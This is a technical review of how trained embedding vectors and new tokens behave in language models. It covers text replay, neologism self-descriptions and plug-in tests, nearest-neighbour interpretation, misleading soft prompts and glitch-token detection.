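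The way replay works suggests a reason. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose the stored text contains "The tower was the work of", followed by the builder's name. During training, the name always followed those words and everything before them. The question "Who built it?" puts different words before the answer, and nothing in training made the name likely there. The model might write out the whole text first and then answer from it, but then it would be reading the answer from ordinary text.

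Tarasov and colleagues tested whether such vectors are useful for other tasks. For each item in two multiple-choice benchmarks, they trained a vector to reproduce the item's text and then placed it before that same text. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would give about 25%. The original text was still in the prompt, so the vector was interfering with the model's use of it.

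They also gave a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, only the vector, without the text. It scored 30.9% on ARC-Easy, compared with 54% or 69% with the text, depending on the scoring method. On the harder ARC-Challenge it scored 22.9%, no better than guessing. The model could recite these questions from their vectors, but the vectors gave it little or no help in choosing an answer. However, these benchmarks test whether a model can use a stored question, not whether it can find a fact in a stored article, which would be closer to the case of the Austral Tower.

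A control suggests that putting just any unfamiliar vector at the start of a prompt does not cause the same damage. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark for which the model had to write its answers, vectors trained to reproduce the whole prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero, while random vectors left it nearly intact. In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the first several layers of Llama 3.1 8B from attending to the trained vector. Accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The early computations that let the model reproduce the text also seem to have disrupted its performance on other tasks.

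Tarasov and colleagues conclude that these vectors steer the model but don't encode meaning it can use flexibly. The evidence supports this for vectors trained only on replay. It is weaker for tokens trained on many passages, because those tokens have to work in different contexts from the start.

Other results also suggest that the replay vectors do not represent meaning in any simple way. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starting points. The cosine similarities between these vectors were almost never above 0.8 and often no higher than those between vectors for different texts. In every case they examined, the model made errors at points along the straight line between two working vectors. So no single location in the embedding space stands for a given text, and we would learn little about what a vector stores from its neighbours.

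### Learning a word from a few sentences

*CoLLEGe* (2024) instead trains a generator to produce embeddings that work in new sentences. It first hides the new word in each of a few example sentences. A frozen masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, turns each sentence into features, and the generator combines these into one embedding for the word. A second frozen model must then use the embedding to produce another sentence containing the word, so an embedding that only helped repeat the examples would do badly.

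The second model already knows the words used in training, so the loss can compare each generated embedding with the real one. One part of the loss is the cosine distance between the model's output vectors when it is given the generated embedding and when it is given the real one. Another is the squared difference between its next-token scores in the same two cases. Training on many words therefore teaches the generator what kind of vector the model can use, a constraint that training a vector on a single text doesn't impose.

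The more recent tokens of Hewitt and colleagues and of Sastre and Rosá also have to work in varied sentences. But they are trained without a generator, so each one has to become usable from its own training sentences alone.

Methods for shortening prompts involve a similar choice between exact storage and usefulness. *Memory Tokens* compares its results with 500xCompressor, a 2024 system that trains an encoder to compress text for tasks such as question answering. On texts of similar length, 500xCompressor with a single compressed token reached a word-overlap score of about 0.6, where 1 is a complete match. The individually trained memory tokens reproduced their texts perfectly. Tarasov and colleagues describe the central open problem as finding a vector that both reproduces a text exactly and preserves its meaning in a usable form.

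## Asking a model what a newly trained word means

If a model can use the meaning of a trained vector, it may also be able to put that meaning into words. Llama's summary of the Austral Tower was an attempt to do this. Hewitt and colleagues studied such descriptions more systematically, using tokens trained to stand for a trait of an answer, such as brevity or flattery. Traits are easier to check than facts because researchers can measure how strongly an answer shows them. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

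### Training a word on a trait

Hewitt and colleagues call their tokens neologisms, or new words. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model from Google. For each trait, they took 700 questions from a public collection and had a stronger model answer each one three times under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a [new word] answer" at the end of each question. Gemma's training data therefore paired the new word with answers that showed the trait, but included no description of the trait.

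They tested the word on 100 other questions and reported how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers it closed:

g = (x − b) / (t − b),

where b is the average score of Gemma's ordinary answers, t that of the training answers, and x that of Gemma's answers with the new word. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787.1 words, the concise training answers 90.1, and Gemma's answers with the new word 54.0. This gives g = (54.0 − 787.1) / (90.1 − 787.1) = 1.05, or 105%, so the answers were even shorter than those in the training data.

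The new words closed an average of 92% of the gap across seven traits. The one clear failure was the word for long answers, which closed 36%. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five topics, such as islands or payments, that Gemma had to work into answers about something else. Four of these five words did about as well as an explicit instruction.

Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word closed an average of only 46% of the gap in Gemma across five traits. The comparison favours the trained words, which had 2,100 examples each, but larger models did much better with the same ten examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, reached 96%.

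A further experiment used a trait that has no ordinary name. An answer had this trait, labeled "likely", if Gemini gave it a clearly higher average probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a word trained for the trait, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. A trained word can thus be useful even when the instruction it replaces would be hard to write.

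### The loss and the sign of its reference term

The towers' training raised the probability of the text that followed the token. Hewitt and colleagues instead paired each answer that had the trait (y⁺) with one of Gemma's ordinary answers (y⁻). Their loss has two parts, which in corrected form are

L = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)) − log (p₀(y⁺)/p₀(y⁻))]) − log σ(β log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺))).

Here p is the probability the model currently assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The part before the middle minus sign is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on preferences. This loss falls when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more than it did before training. The part after the minus sign is an anchor, which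 falls when y⁺ itself becomes more probable.

The anchor is needed because the comparison alone can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). For example, if the log-probability of y⁺ falls from −50 to −60 and that of y⁻ falls from −40 to −70, the difference rises from −10 to +10. This lowers the DPO loss, although the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer. Hewitt and colleagues call their anchored version "APO-up". The main text of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' paper defines only APO-zero and APO-down, but it allows for other variants of this general form.

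In the October 2025 preprint, the equation has a plus sign in front of the reference term, log (p₀(y⁺)/p₀(y⁻)). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define the reward of an answer as

r(y) = β log (p(y)/p₀(y)),

and DPO uses r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). Written out, this gives the reference term a minus sign. The plus is probably a misprint, though the equation alone can't tell us what the code computed.

The sign error would change how hard the comparison pushes the new vector but not the direction of the push, because the reference term does not depend on that vector. Suppose y⁺ starts out 10 log units less likely than y⁻, and β is 0.2. With the minus sign, the quantity inside σ starts at 0 and the push starts at half its maximum strength. With the plus sign, the quantity starts at −4 and the push at 98% of its maximum, so the comparison would outweigh the anchor for longer.

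Hewitt and colleagues also trained words with an ordinary next-word loss, and the average share of the gap closed fell from 92% to 70%. The difference was largest for answers that use the word "like" as often as possible (103%, against 30% with the ordinary loss). There was almost no difference for short answers, and the ordinary loss did slightly better for wrong answers.

### Asking for synonyms and descriptions

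Hewitt and colleagues call a model's own account of a new word self-verbalization. In one of their two methods, they asked Gemma to list five synonyms before answering, then added the request from training, "Give me a [new word] answer". They also wrote the opening of Gemma's reply ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms"), which commits the model to a list without suggesting its contents.

Longer descriptions came from a questionnaire of twelve prompts, which combined four requests with three framings. The requests were for synonyms, a description of what such answers are like, the sentiment of the coming answer, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. The framings were no stated reason, the user's wish to understand the model's behaviour, and the user's wish to understand it as a language model. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the twelve replies into a single instruction. For comparison,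 Gemini also received Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the new word.

Some of the replies are apt. Gemma wrote that answers of the "wrong" kind show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", and for the long-answer word it gave "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous". Earlier studies found something similar in models whose parameters had been retrained. For example, a model that learned to make risky bets became more likely to describe itself as risky. Gemma itself was not retrained, so whatever lets it turn a vector into a description was there before the new word was added.

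Other descriptions are useless. Gemma's synonyms for the "wrong" word were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". After one of these lists, Gemma added that the answer was "big", which at least showed the trait. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the same work, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when such descriptions succeed.

### The plug-in test

In what Hewitt and colleagues call the plug-in test, the description takes the new word's place in the prompt, so that "Give me a [new word] answer" becomes, for example, "Give me an exact answer". The table shows how much of the gap each replacement closed:

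| Trait of the answer | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

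Single synonyms are a poor substitute for the trained word, and the averages overstate how well they work. About half of the average for first synonyms comes from one word, "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for one-sentence answers. Without that trait, the average falls to 15%. The average for best synonyms is higher than anyone choosing a synonym in advance could expect, because each was picked for its score after all the synonyms had been tried.

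Long descriptions did far better, but a high score does not make a description accurate. The description for wrong answers, which closed 127% of the gap, was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a random string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The training answers were supposed to contain factual or other errors, not gibberish. But a second model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and gibberish can score very high. The description for refusals had a similar defect. It included instructions to use odd symbols and truncated phrases, yet it closed 76% of the gap.

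The test therefore shows that a description produces the measured trait, but not that it leads to the same answers as the new word. Asking judges to tell the two sets of answers apart would be a stricter test, which the description for wrong answers would probably fail.

### Descriptions written by a second model

Gemini wrote the long descriptions that Hewitt and colleagues tested, working from Gemma's replies. Those replies often display the trait as well as describing it, so Gemini could have based its descriptions on the displayed behaviour even if Gemma's own account was wrong.

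Hewitt and colleagues raise this possibility for the word "like". Gemma's replies to the questionnaire described such answers as focusing on individual elements or containing one isolated thought. The replies never mentioned frequent use of "like", but Gemma wrote sentences such as "I'm, like, responding this way, you know?" Gemini's instruction then included the frequent use of "like" and closed 32% of the gap, while the best of Gemma's own synonyms closed 5%.

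The problem may extend to flattery, where the description closed 100%. Gemma described flattering answers as "almost robotic" and "overly formal" in one reply, and as clever and playful in two others, without mentioning praise. Yet the same replies praised the user's insight and sharp mind, and Gemini's instruction began with a warm compliment to the user. Gemma's account was still partly right, because it also wrote in several replies that it would be warm and admiring.

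A simple control would be to give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma wrote using the new word, with no questions about its meaning. If Gemini's description based on those answers did as well in the plug-in test, the questionnaire would have added nothing beyond what an observer could learn from Gemma's ordinary use of the word. Testing Gemma's questionnaire replies directly, without a summary, would show how well Gemma's own explanations work.

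### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The plug-in test began with an early experiment on one-sentence answers. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word. Gemma's answer included a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and similar words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* recounts that the researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and at first took the list for a negative result.

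They then ended questions with "Give me a lack answer", and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. In reply to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and ended with "Repeat." The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, where nobody had trained a new word. Their median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

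Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These words seem odd to people, or unrelated to the trait, but they cause the trait in models. Another of their examples is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers somewhat more flattering.

The effect of "lack" is large, and the rest of the prompt does not explain it, because "record", another noun that Gemma offered for one-sentence answers, left the average at 42.8 sentences in the same kind of prompt. It is less clear that "lack" is a "machine-only" synonym. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well take it to mean an answer that lacks something, and give a short one. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of what the word suggests, and did not ask other people how they would respond to it.

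The models might also read "lack" as a slip for another word. Hewitt and colleagues note that it shares no token fragments with synonyms such as "laconic", but a model can correct a misspelling without shared fragments. According to an unofficial online summary of their paper's conference version, "lack" also shortened GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, and GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". If the summary is right, GPT-5 may have treated "lack" as an error and corrected it.

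A synonym should also be specific to its trait. The preprint scores each word only on the trait it was offered for, so we can't tell whether "lack" also produces refusals or wrong answers. Scoring every synonym on all seven traits would help distinguish words that share a meaning with the trained word from words that simply make the model answer badly.

### Traces of the starting word

Three of the new words began as copies of "accurate" and the other four as copies of "single", and several of the synonyms resemble these starting words:

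| Trait | Starting word | Synonyms offered, with the share of the gap each closed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | accurate | detailed −6%, extensive 11%, lengthy 13%, prolific 4% |
| Short | accurate | exact 36%, precise 48%, accurate 27%, identical 58% |
| One sentence | accurate | statement 86%, declaration 51%, record 0%, text 60% |
| Uses "like" often | single | solitary 2%, lone 1%, isolated 1%, single 5% |
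| Flattering | single | unmatched 17%, unrivaled 25%, uncommon 10%, unique 17% |
| Refuses | single | ineffective 23%, unproductive 38%, inefficient 15%, nonfunctional 44% |
| Wrong | single | small 14%, tiny 24%, little 14%, mini 14% |

(The preprint gives two different word counts for "detailed", which is why it closes −1% of the gap in one table and −6% in the other.)

For the word meaning short answers, Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and even "accurate" itself. For the word meaning frequent use of "like", it offered "solitary", "lone" and "single", which are unrelated to the trait. The questionnaire contains similar traces. When Gemma described the word for one-sentence answers, it once called its example an "accurate" answer, in quotation marks.

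The likely reason is that a trained vector is the sum of its starting point and everything training added:

e = e₀ + Δ.

Training changes only what lowers the loss, so any part of "single" that makes no difference to how often the model writes "like" stays in the vector. It can then affect the answer when the model gets a different kind of request, such as one for synonyms. That answer partly describes e₀, although the researcher wants to know about Δ. "Unmatched" and "unrivaled" may reflect both, since they combine praise with the idea of being the only one.

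The starting word also affects how we should read the plug-in scores. "Accurate" alone closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so it was not neutral for this trait. "Exact" closed 36% of the gap measured from Gemma's ordinary answers, but only 12% of the remaining gap measured from the answers that "accurate" produced. "Identical" closed 43% of that remaining gap. For "like", the best synonym was the starting word itself.

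This confound does not affect the 92% for the trained words, because that figure measures behaviour, not descriptions. It also does not explain every synonym. The word for long answers began as "accurate" too, but Gemma's synonyms for it describe length.

The October 2025 preprint does not test for this confound. It has no runs with other starting words, and its comparison questions leave out the new word, so they can't show how Gemma would have answered with an untrained copy of "single". The easiest check would be to ask Gemma for synonyms of that copy before training. A better one would be to train every trait from several starting words, including a random vector. If "solitary" and "lone" disappeared when the word for "like" began as "accurate", they came from the starting word. Synonyms that stayed the same across all starting words would be much more likely to describe what the model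 learned.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), a later study of Mistral 7B, provides some indirect evidence. Both of its new words started from "general". For a word trained on short answers, the model gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct", and for one trained on answers for children, it gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". None of these resembles "general", so a model's answers don't always reflect the starting word. But this study also used a different model and different training data, and "general" may be too vague to be recognizable in the answers.

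### Fine-tuning, skills and steering vectors

Park and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a new word could replace fine-tuning. They compared the word with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers. The word had 4,096 trainable numbers, and LoRA had about 3.4 million. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap, and LoRA closed 86.9% as measured by its median answer. LoRA's average answer was longer than the original model's because the LoRA-trained model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. For child-friendly answers, the word closed 69.2% of the gap and LoRA closed 60.3%.

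This doesn't show that words are better than fine-tuning in general, because Park and colleagues used the same settings for both and did not search for good LoRA settings. An ordinary instruction did about as well as the word for short answers and better for child-friendly ones, where it scored 85.7%. The word's main advantage is that the user can leave it out and get the original model back.

When Park and colleagues asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes produced made-up words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, which the model had never learned to produce. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented their model from writing newly trained words. An odd word in a self-description therefore does not always indicate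 a concept that people have no name for.

*Skill Neologisms* (ICML 2026) extends the method from styles to skills. Every training example requires the target skill along with others the model already has, so the new word should come to stand for what the examples have in common. On a synthetic task, words trained separately also worked in combination, and the paper reports a similar result for natural language on the Skill-Mix benchmark. The same principle could help with entities. A token for a tower should encode more about the tower, and less about the style of an encyclopedia, if its training passages share nothing except the tower.

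A new word can also help describe a vector obtained by other means, such as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, researchers made a steering vector for "evil" by subtracting the average hidden state of normal answers from that of evil answers. They then trained a new word on answers that the model wrote with this vector added. The model described the word as meaning mostly existential dread, with only a little evil.

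To test this description without using the new word, the researchers told the model to be dreadful but not evil. The hidden states for these answers lay about as far along the "evil" vector as those for steered answers, but a judge model gave them an average score of only 18.71 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92.89 for steered answers. So the vector encoded something besides evil, and the self-description had helped the researchers find it. When they instead trained a word on the original evil answers, the model described it as evil.

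All these methods rely on the model's existing ability to describe an unfamiliar vector. Other methods train that ability. *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, for example, trains an adapter, and researchers can score its descriptions directly because the right answers are known. The risk is that the adapter learns which topics are common in its training data and names those when a vector is unclear. Testing it on topics absent from the training data would show whether this happens.

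### A plug-in test for facts about an entity

These results transfer only partly to entities. Brevity is a single quantity, so a description passes the test if it makes answers short enough. But a tower has a city, a builder, a height and an opening date, and a description can get one right and the rest wrong. A single score for "answers about the tower" would not show which ones were right.

With an entity, it is again unclear where the facts come from. If the model described the Eiffel token as "the Eiffel Tower", replacing the token with those words would produce correct answers to almost every question. The description would pass this test even though it gives only the name, because the frozen model would supply the other facts.

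A better measure would compare the token and its description fact by fact. For each fact i, a researcher would choose a right answer and a similar wrong one, and compute the difference in log-probability that was suggested above for Montevideo and Buenos Aires. Let Tᵢ be this difference with the trained token in the question, Dᵢ the difference with the description in its place, and Uᵢ the difference with an untrained token. Then

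F = 1 − Σ|Tᵢ − Dᵢ| / Σ|Tᵢ − Uᵢ|.

F is 1 if the description has exactly the same effect as the token on every fact, and 0 if it is no closer to the token than the untrained one is. Suppose the three values for the Austral Tower's city, builder and height are 2.0, −0.5 and 0.1 with the token, 3.0, −0.4 and 0.1 with the description "a large tower in Montevideo", and −1.0, −0.3 and 0.0 with the untrained token. The differences between token and description add up to 1.1 and those between token and untrained token to 3.3, so F = 1 − 1.1/3.3 ≈ 0.67. (These values are invented.)

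A description scores better if it matches the token's mistakes as well as its correct answers, because the aim is to find out what the token means to the model rather than what is true of the tower. The measure is unreliable when training had almost no effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

F should also be computed separately for facts that the description states and facts that it leaves out. For the Eiffel Tower, both results could be high, because the model may already know the facts that the description omits. The model has no such knowledge of an invented tower, so if the token led to the right builder but a description without the builder's name did not, the vector would contain a fact that the model had failed to report. That result would be evidence against treating self-descriptions as a complete list of what a vector holds.

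## What a vector's nearest words do and do not show

A model can make errors when it generates a description of a trained vector. Nearest-neighbour analysis avoids these errors because the model generates no text. A researcher compares the vector with every row of the embedding table, usually by cosine similarity, and lists the closest words. But each comparison reduces thousands of numbers to one, so a high value may come from shared meaning, similar spelling, similar frequency, or something that nearly all the vectors in the table have in common.

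### Meaning and spelling in the same vector

Even the vector of an ordinary word mixes several kinds of information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) give the example of "boat" in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. To predict text well, a model needs to represent that a boat is a vehicle that floats and can carry people. It also helps to represent that "boat" is a lowercase English noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". So "ship" could be near "boat" because of its meaning, and "coat" because of its sound.

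Feucht and colleagues separated the two kinds of information using the parts of Llama 2-7B that copy text. The attention step in each layer consists of several units called heads. Some heads copy exact tokens from earlier in the prompt, and others copy the meaning of a word without its exact form. Each head multiplies a hidden state by a matrix V, which compresses it, and then by a matrix O, which expands the result to full size again. The product OV determines what information the head passes on. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 heads that best copy meanings,

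L = Σ OₕVₕ,

and multiplied hidden states by L before comparing them. They call L a concept lens. The same sum over the 80 heads that best copy exact tokens is a token lens.

Feucht and colleagues tested the lenses on analogies. If the model represents the relation between a country and its capital consistently, Athens − Greece + China should give a vector close to Beijing. They took the hidden state of each name after the words "She travelled to", did the arithmetic, and checked whether the right answer was the nearest of all the words in the task. It was nearest in 47% of cases with raw hidden states and in 80% with the concept lens, which is about as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. For changes of word form, such as "code" to "coding", they report about 30% with raw hidden states and about 80% with the token lens.

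A fixed matrix can't add facts about a particular city, so the raw vectors must already have encoded which capital belongs to which country, and other information obscured it. Accuracy also stayed the same when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the concept lens's 4,096 directions. Most of the vector was therefore irrelevant to the analogy, but ordinary cosine similarity uses all of it.

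The method has limits that matter for entities. The right answer only had to rank above the other words in the task, not the whole vocabulary. The method worked poorly for several relations, including the one between countries and their national parks. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some relations are too complex for this kind of arithmetic and that others link many things to one. Opposites can't work at all, because possible − impossible can equal impossible − possible only if the two vectors are identical. The lenses are also built for hidden states, so to use them on a trained token such as the one for the Austral Tower, a researcher would first have to run the model on a sentence that contains the token.

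In embedding tables, spelling matters most among a token's closest neighbours. When Khatir and colleagues linked each token to fewer neighbours, the resulting groups followed word form more closely. The first few words in a list of neighbours may therefore be the least informative about meaning.

### Prompts that solve one task and read as another

Researchers often interpret a trained prompt by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest word, a step that *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) calls "unembedding". Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far the resulting text can be from what the prompt does. They trained prompts for a frozen GPT-2 Large model on five classification tasks, and at the same time pulled each prompt towards an unrelated text. The loss was

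ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ |p − t|² / n,

where p is the trained prompt, ℓ(p) is its loss on the task, t contains the input embeddings of the unrelated text, and n is the number of vectors. The constant γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull.

Khashabi and colleagues used 62 unrelated texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. Each prompt started as an exact copy of its text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the pull:

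| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| Topic of a news story | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

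One learned prompt sorted film reviews into five grades, although its nearest words formed a line of computer code. Pulling prompts towards an accurate description of their own task reduced accuracy by about 1.5% on average, the same as pulling them towards irrelevant text.

This is possible because many vectors have the same nearest word. Take a vocabulary of two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) are closer to the first word, as is every other point on that side of the diagonal. Each word in a real vocabulary has a region like this in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the model's layers can still produce very different outputs for two points within it. Khashabi and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

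The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist, but not that ordinary training usually produces them, because Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained each prompt to be close to the wrong text. Even then, the prompts' nearest words did not always match that text exactly, and some of the words that differed were related to the task. "Terrible" appeared in two prompts for grading reviews, and "Category" in one for sorting news.

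The result is also weaker for a single trained token. With prompts of only four vectors, the overlap with the unrelated text was below 60% when accuracy stayed high. A long prompt can apparently spread the necessary information over many vectors while each stays close to an irrelevant word, but a token for a tower has only one vector to hold all of it.

### What the neighbours of trained tokens depend on

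More recent studies suggest that a trained token's neighbours depend largely on its starting point and on what it had to do. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a token for each of 15 instructions, such as answering in Spanish. Each token started as the average of the embeddings in its written instruction, which for a language token included the language's name. After training, the nearest word to each language token was the name of its language, at a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52. Radevski and colleagues attribute this result to the starting point.

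They also trained a token to combine two instructions. It started at zero, and a penalty kept it from resembling the instruction tokens. Its nearest words had cosines of only about 0.09 to 0.10. A random vector of 4,096 numbers typically has a cosine within about 0.016 of zero with any given word, but its best match among 128,256 words would be around 0.07, so the combining token's nearest words were almost meaningless. Even so, on pairs of instructions that were not in the token's training data, Qwen3-8B followed both instructions 76.9% of the time with this token between them, compared with 66.4% with the word "and".

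A close neighbour can also behave differently from the token. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained tokens for undesirable traits, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and started each one as a copy of "thing". In Qwen and Gemma, the trained vector ended up far from "thing". In OLMo, its cosine with "thing" was still 0.77, but typing "thing" did not have the same effect as the token. At that cosine, the vector's component at right angles to "thing" is √(1 − 0.77²) ≈ 0.64 times its length, which is large enough that it could encode something "thing" does not.

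The best evidence that a vector's nearest neighbours reflect what it does comes from models that process both images and text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained prompts for detecting objects. When the query left out the object's name, the trained tokens had to replace it, and their nearest image patches showed that object. When the query included the name, the tokens worked as general instructions and did not match the object. Replacing each trained token with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement in performance, which showed that the neighbours were a fair summary of what the tokens did in this case.

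By the same reasoning, the Eiffel token was more likely to resemble the tower's name than the Austral token was, because the Eiffel token replaced that name in its training text, while the Austral token always appeared beside the name. A lack of tower-like neighbours would therefore not show that the Austral vector had encoded nothing from its training.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some rows of an embedding table have neighbours but almost no learned content. Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, so the vocabulary can include tokens that the model's training text almost never contains. The best known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which several GPT models could not repeat when asked. An unfamiliar name made of ordinary tokens is different, because training has adjusted the vector of each token.

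*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how to find these tokens from the model's parameters. One sign is the length of the input embedding. If a token never appears in the training text, training never uses its input embedding to predict anything, and the penalty that many training procedures place on large parameters can shrink that embedding.

The other sign is a shared direction in the table the model uses to choose its next word. The model compares the current hidden state h with the output row uᵢ of each token i and gives that token a probability pᵢ. Whenever token i is not the correct next word, gradient descent changes its row by

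Δuᵢ = −η pᵢ h,

where η is the learning rate. A token that is absent from the training text is never the correct word, so this is the only kind of update its row gets from the prediction loss. Training pushes all such tokens away from the same hidden states, and their rows drift in a common direction. Researchers can estimate this direction by averaging the rows of tokens that they know to be unused, and then look for other tokens close to the average. In models with a single table for input and output, the input embeddings drift in the same way.

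Land and Bartolo then checked the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat the tokens. The tokens they confirmed typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, which would be roughly 130 to 1,280 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,256.

Later counts can be much higher because they use broader definitions. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or 17% of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B. But a model can miscount the letters of a word it understands, so these figures don't measure how many rows lack training. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

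A token's vector can fail to lead to facts that the model has. In one example, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", written as ordinary tokens, but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of the failures caused by glitch tokens across ten models, without changing any parameters, by replacing the tokens with equivalent sequences of ordinary ones.

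Methods for detecting glitch tokens increasingly rely on more than distance. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two of them. GlitchHunter searches for dense clusters in the embedding table and was tested on 182,517 tokens from seven models. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occur in the training text and treated the nearest neighbours of their average as potential glitch tokens. In that method, a short distance is evidence of missing training, not of shared meaning.

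In the open model GPT-J, the vectors for "SolidGoldMagikarp", "RandomRedditorWithNo" and "petertodd" are close to each other because all three are unusually close to the average of the whole embedding table. Researchers first noticed these tokens because they were also the closest ones to the centres of many unrelated clusters of words. Their closeness to each other is therefore not good evidence that GPT-J groups internet usernames together.

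### A region that seemed to have a meaning

A model can produce definitions even for points in embedding space that correspond to no word. In *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mwatkins (2023) inserted artificial vectors into GPT-J and had the model complete the sentence "A typical definition of … is". The answers depended on the distance from the centroid, the average of all 50,257 input embeddings. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where most real tokens lie, most definitions concerned groups and authority. Between about 2 and 200, many described small, round or pointed objects, and beyond 500 almost all again described a member of a group. The post calls this pattern a crude and bizarre "ontology", a basic division of the world into kinds of things.

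It also reported that the real tokens lie about 2 from the origin and about 1 from the centroid, and described this as the intersection of two hollow shells. A commenter, leogao, objected that any random cloud of points in many dimensions looks like this. He drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and shifted all of them by 3 in every dimension. The points in this single cloud also seem to lie on two shells, because their distance from the origin is close to √(1,000 × (1 + 9)) = 100 and their distance from their own average is close to √1,000 ≈ 32. mwatkins accepted the objection and added a note to the post.

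Geometry also explains part of the pattern in the definitions. The centroid lies 1.718 from the origin, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to it. An artificial vector at distance r from the centroid therefore has a cosine with the centroid of about

1.718 / √(1.718² + r²).

This is 0.96 at a distance of 0.5, 0.17 at 10 and 0.003 at 500. Near the centroid, the model gets little more than the average of all tokens, and far away it gets a random direction, neither of which identifies a word. Another commenter, Joseph Miller, pointed out that GPT-J rescales vectors to a standard length before using them, which removes much of the effect of distance once the direction has stopped changing.

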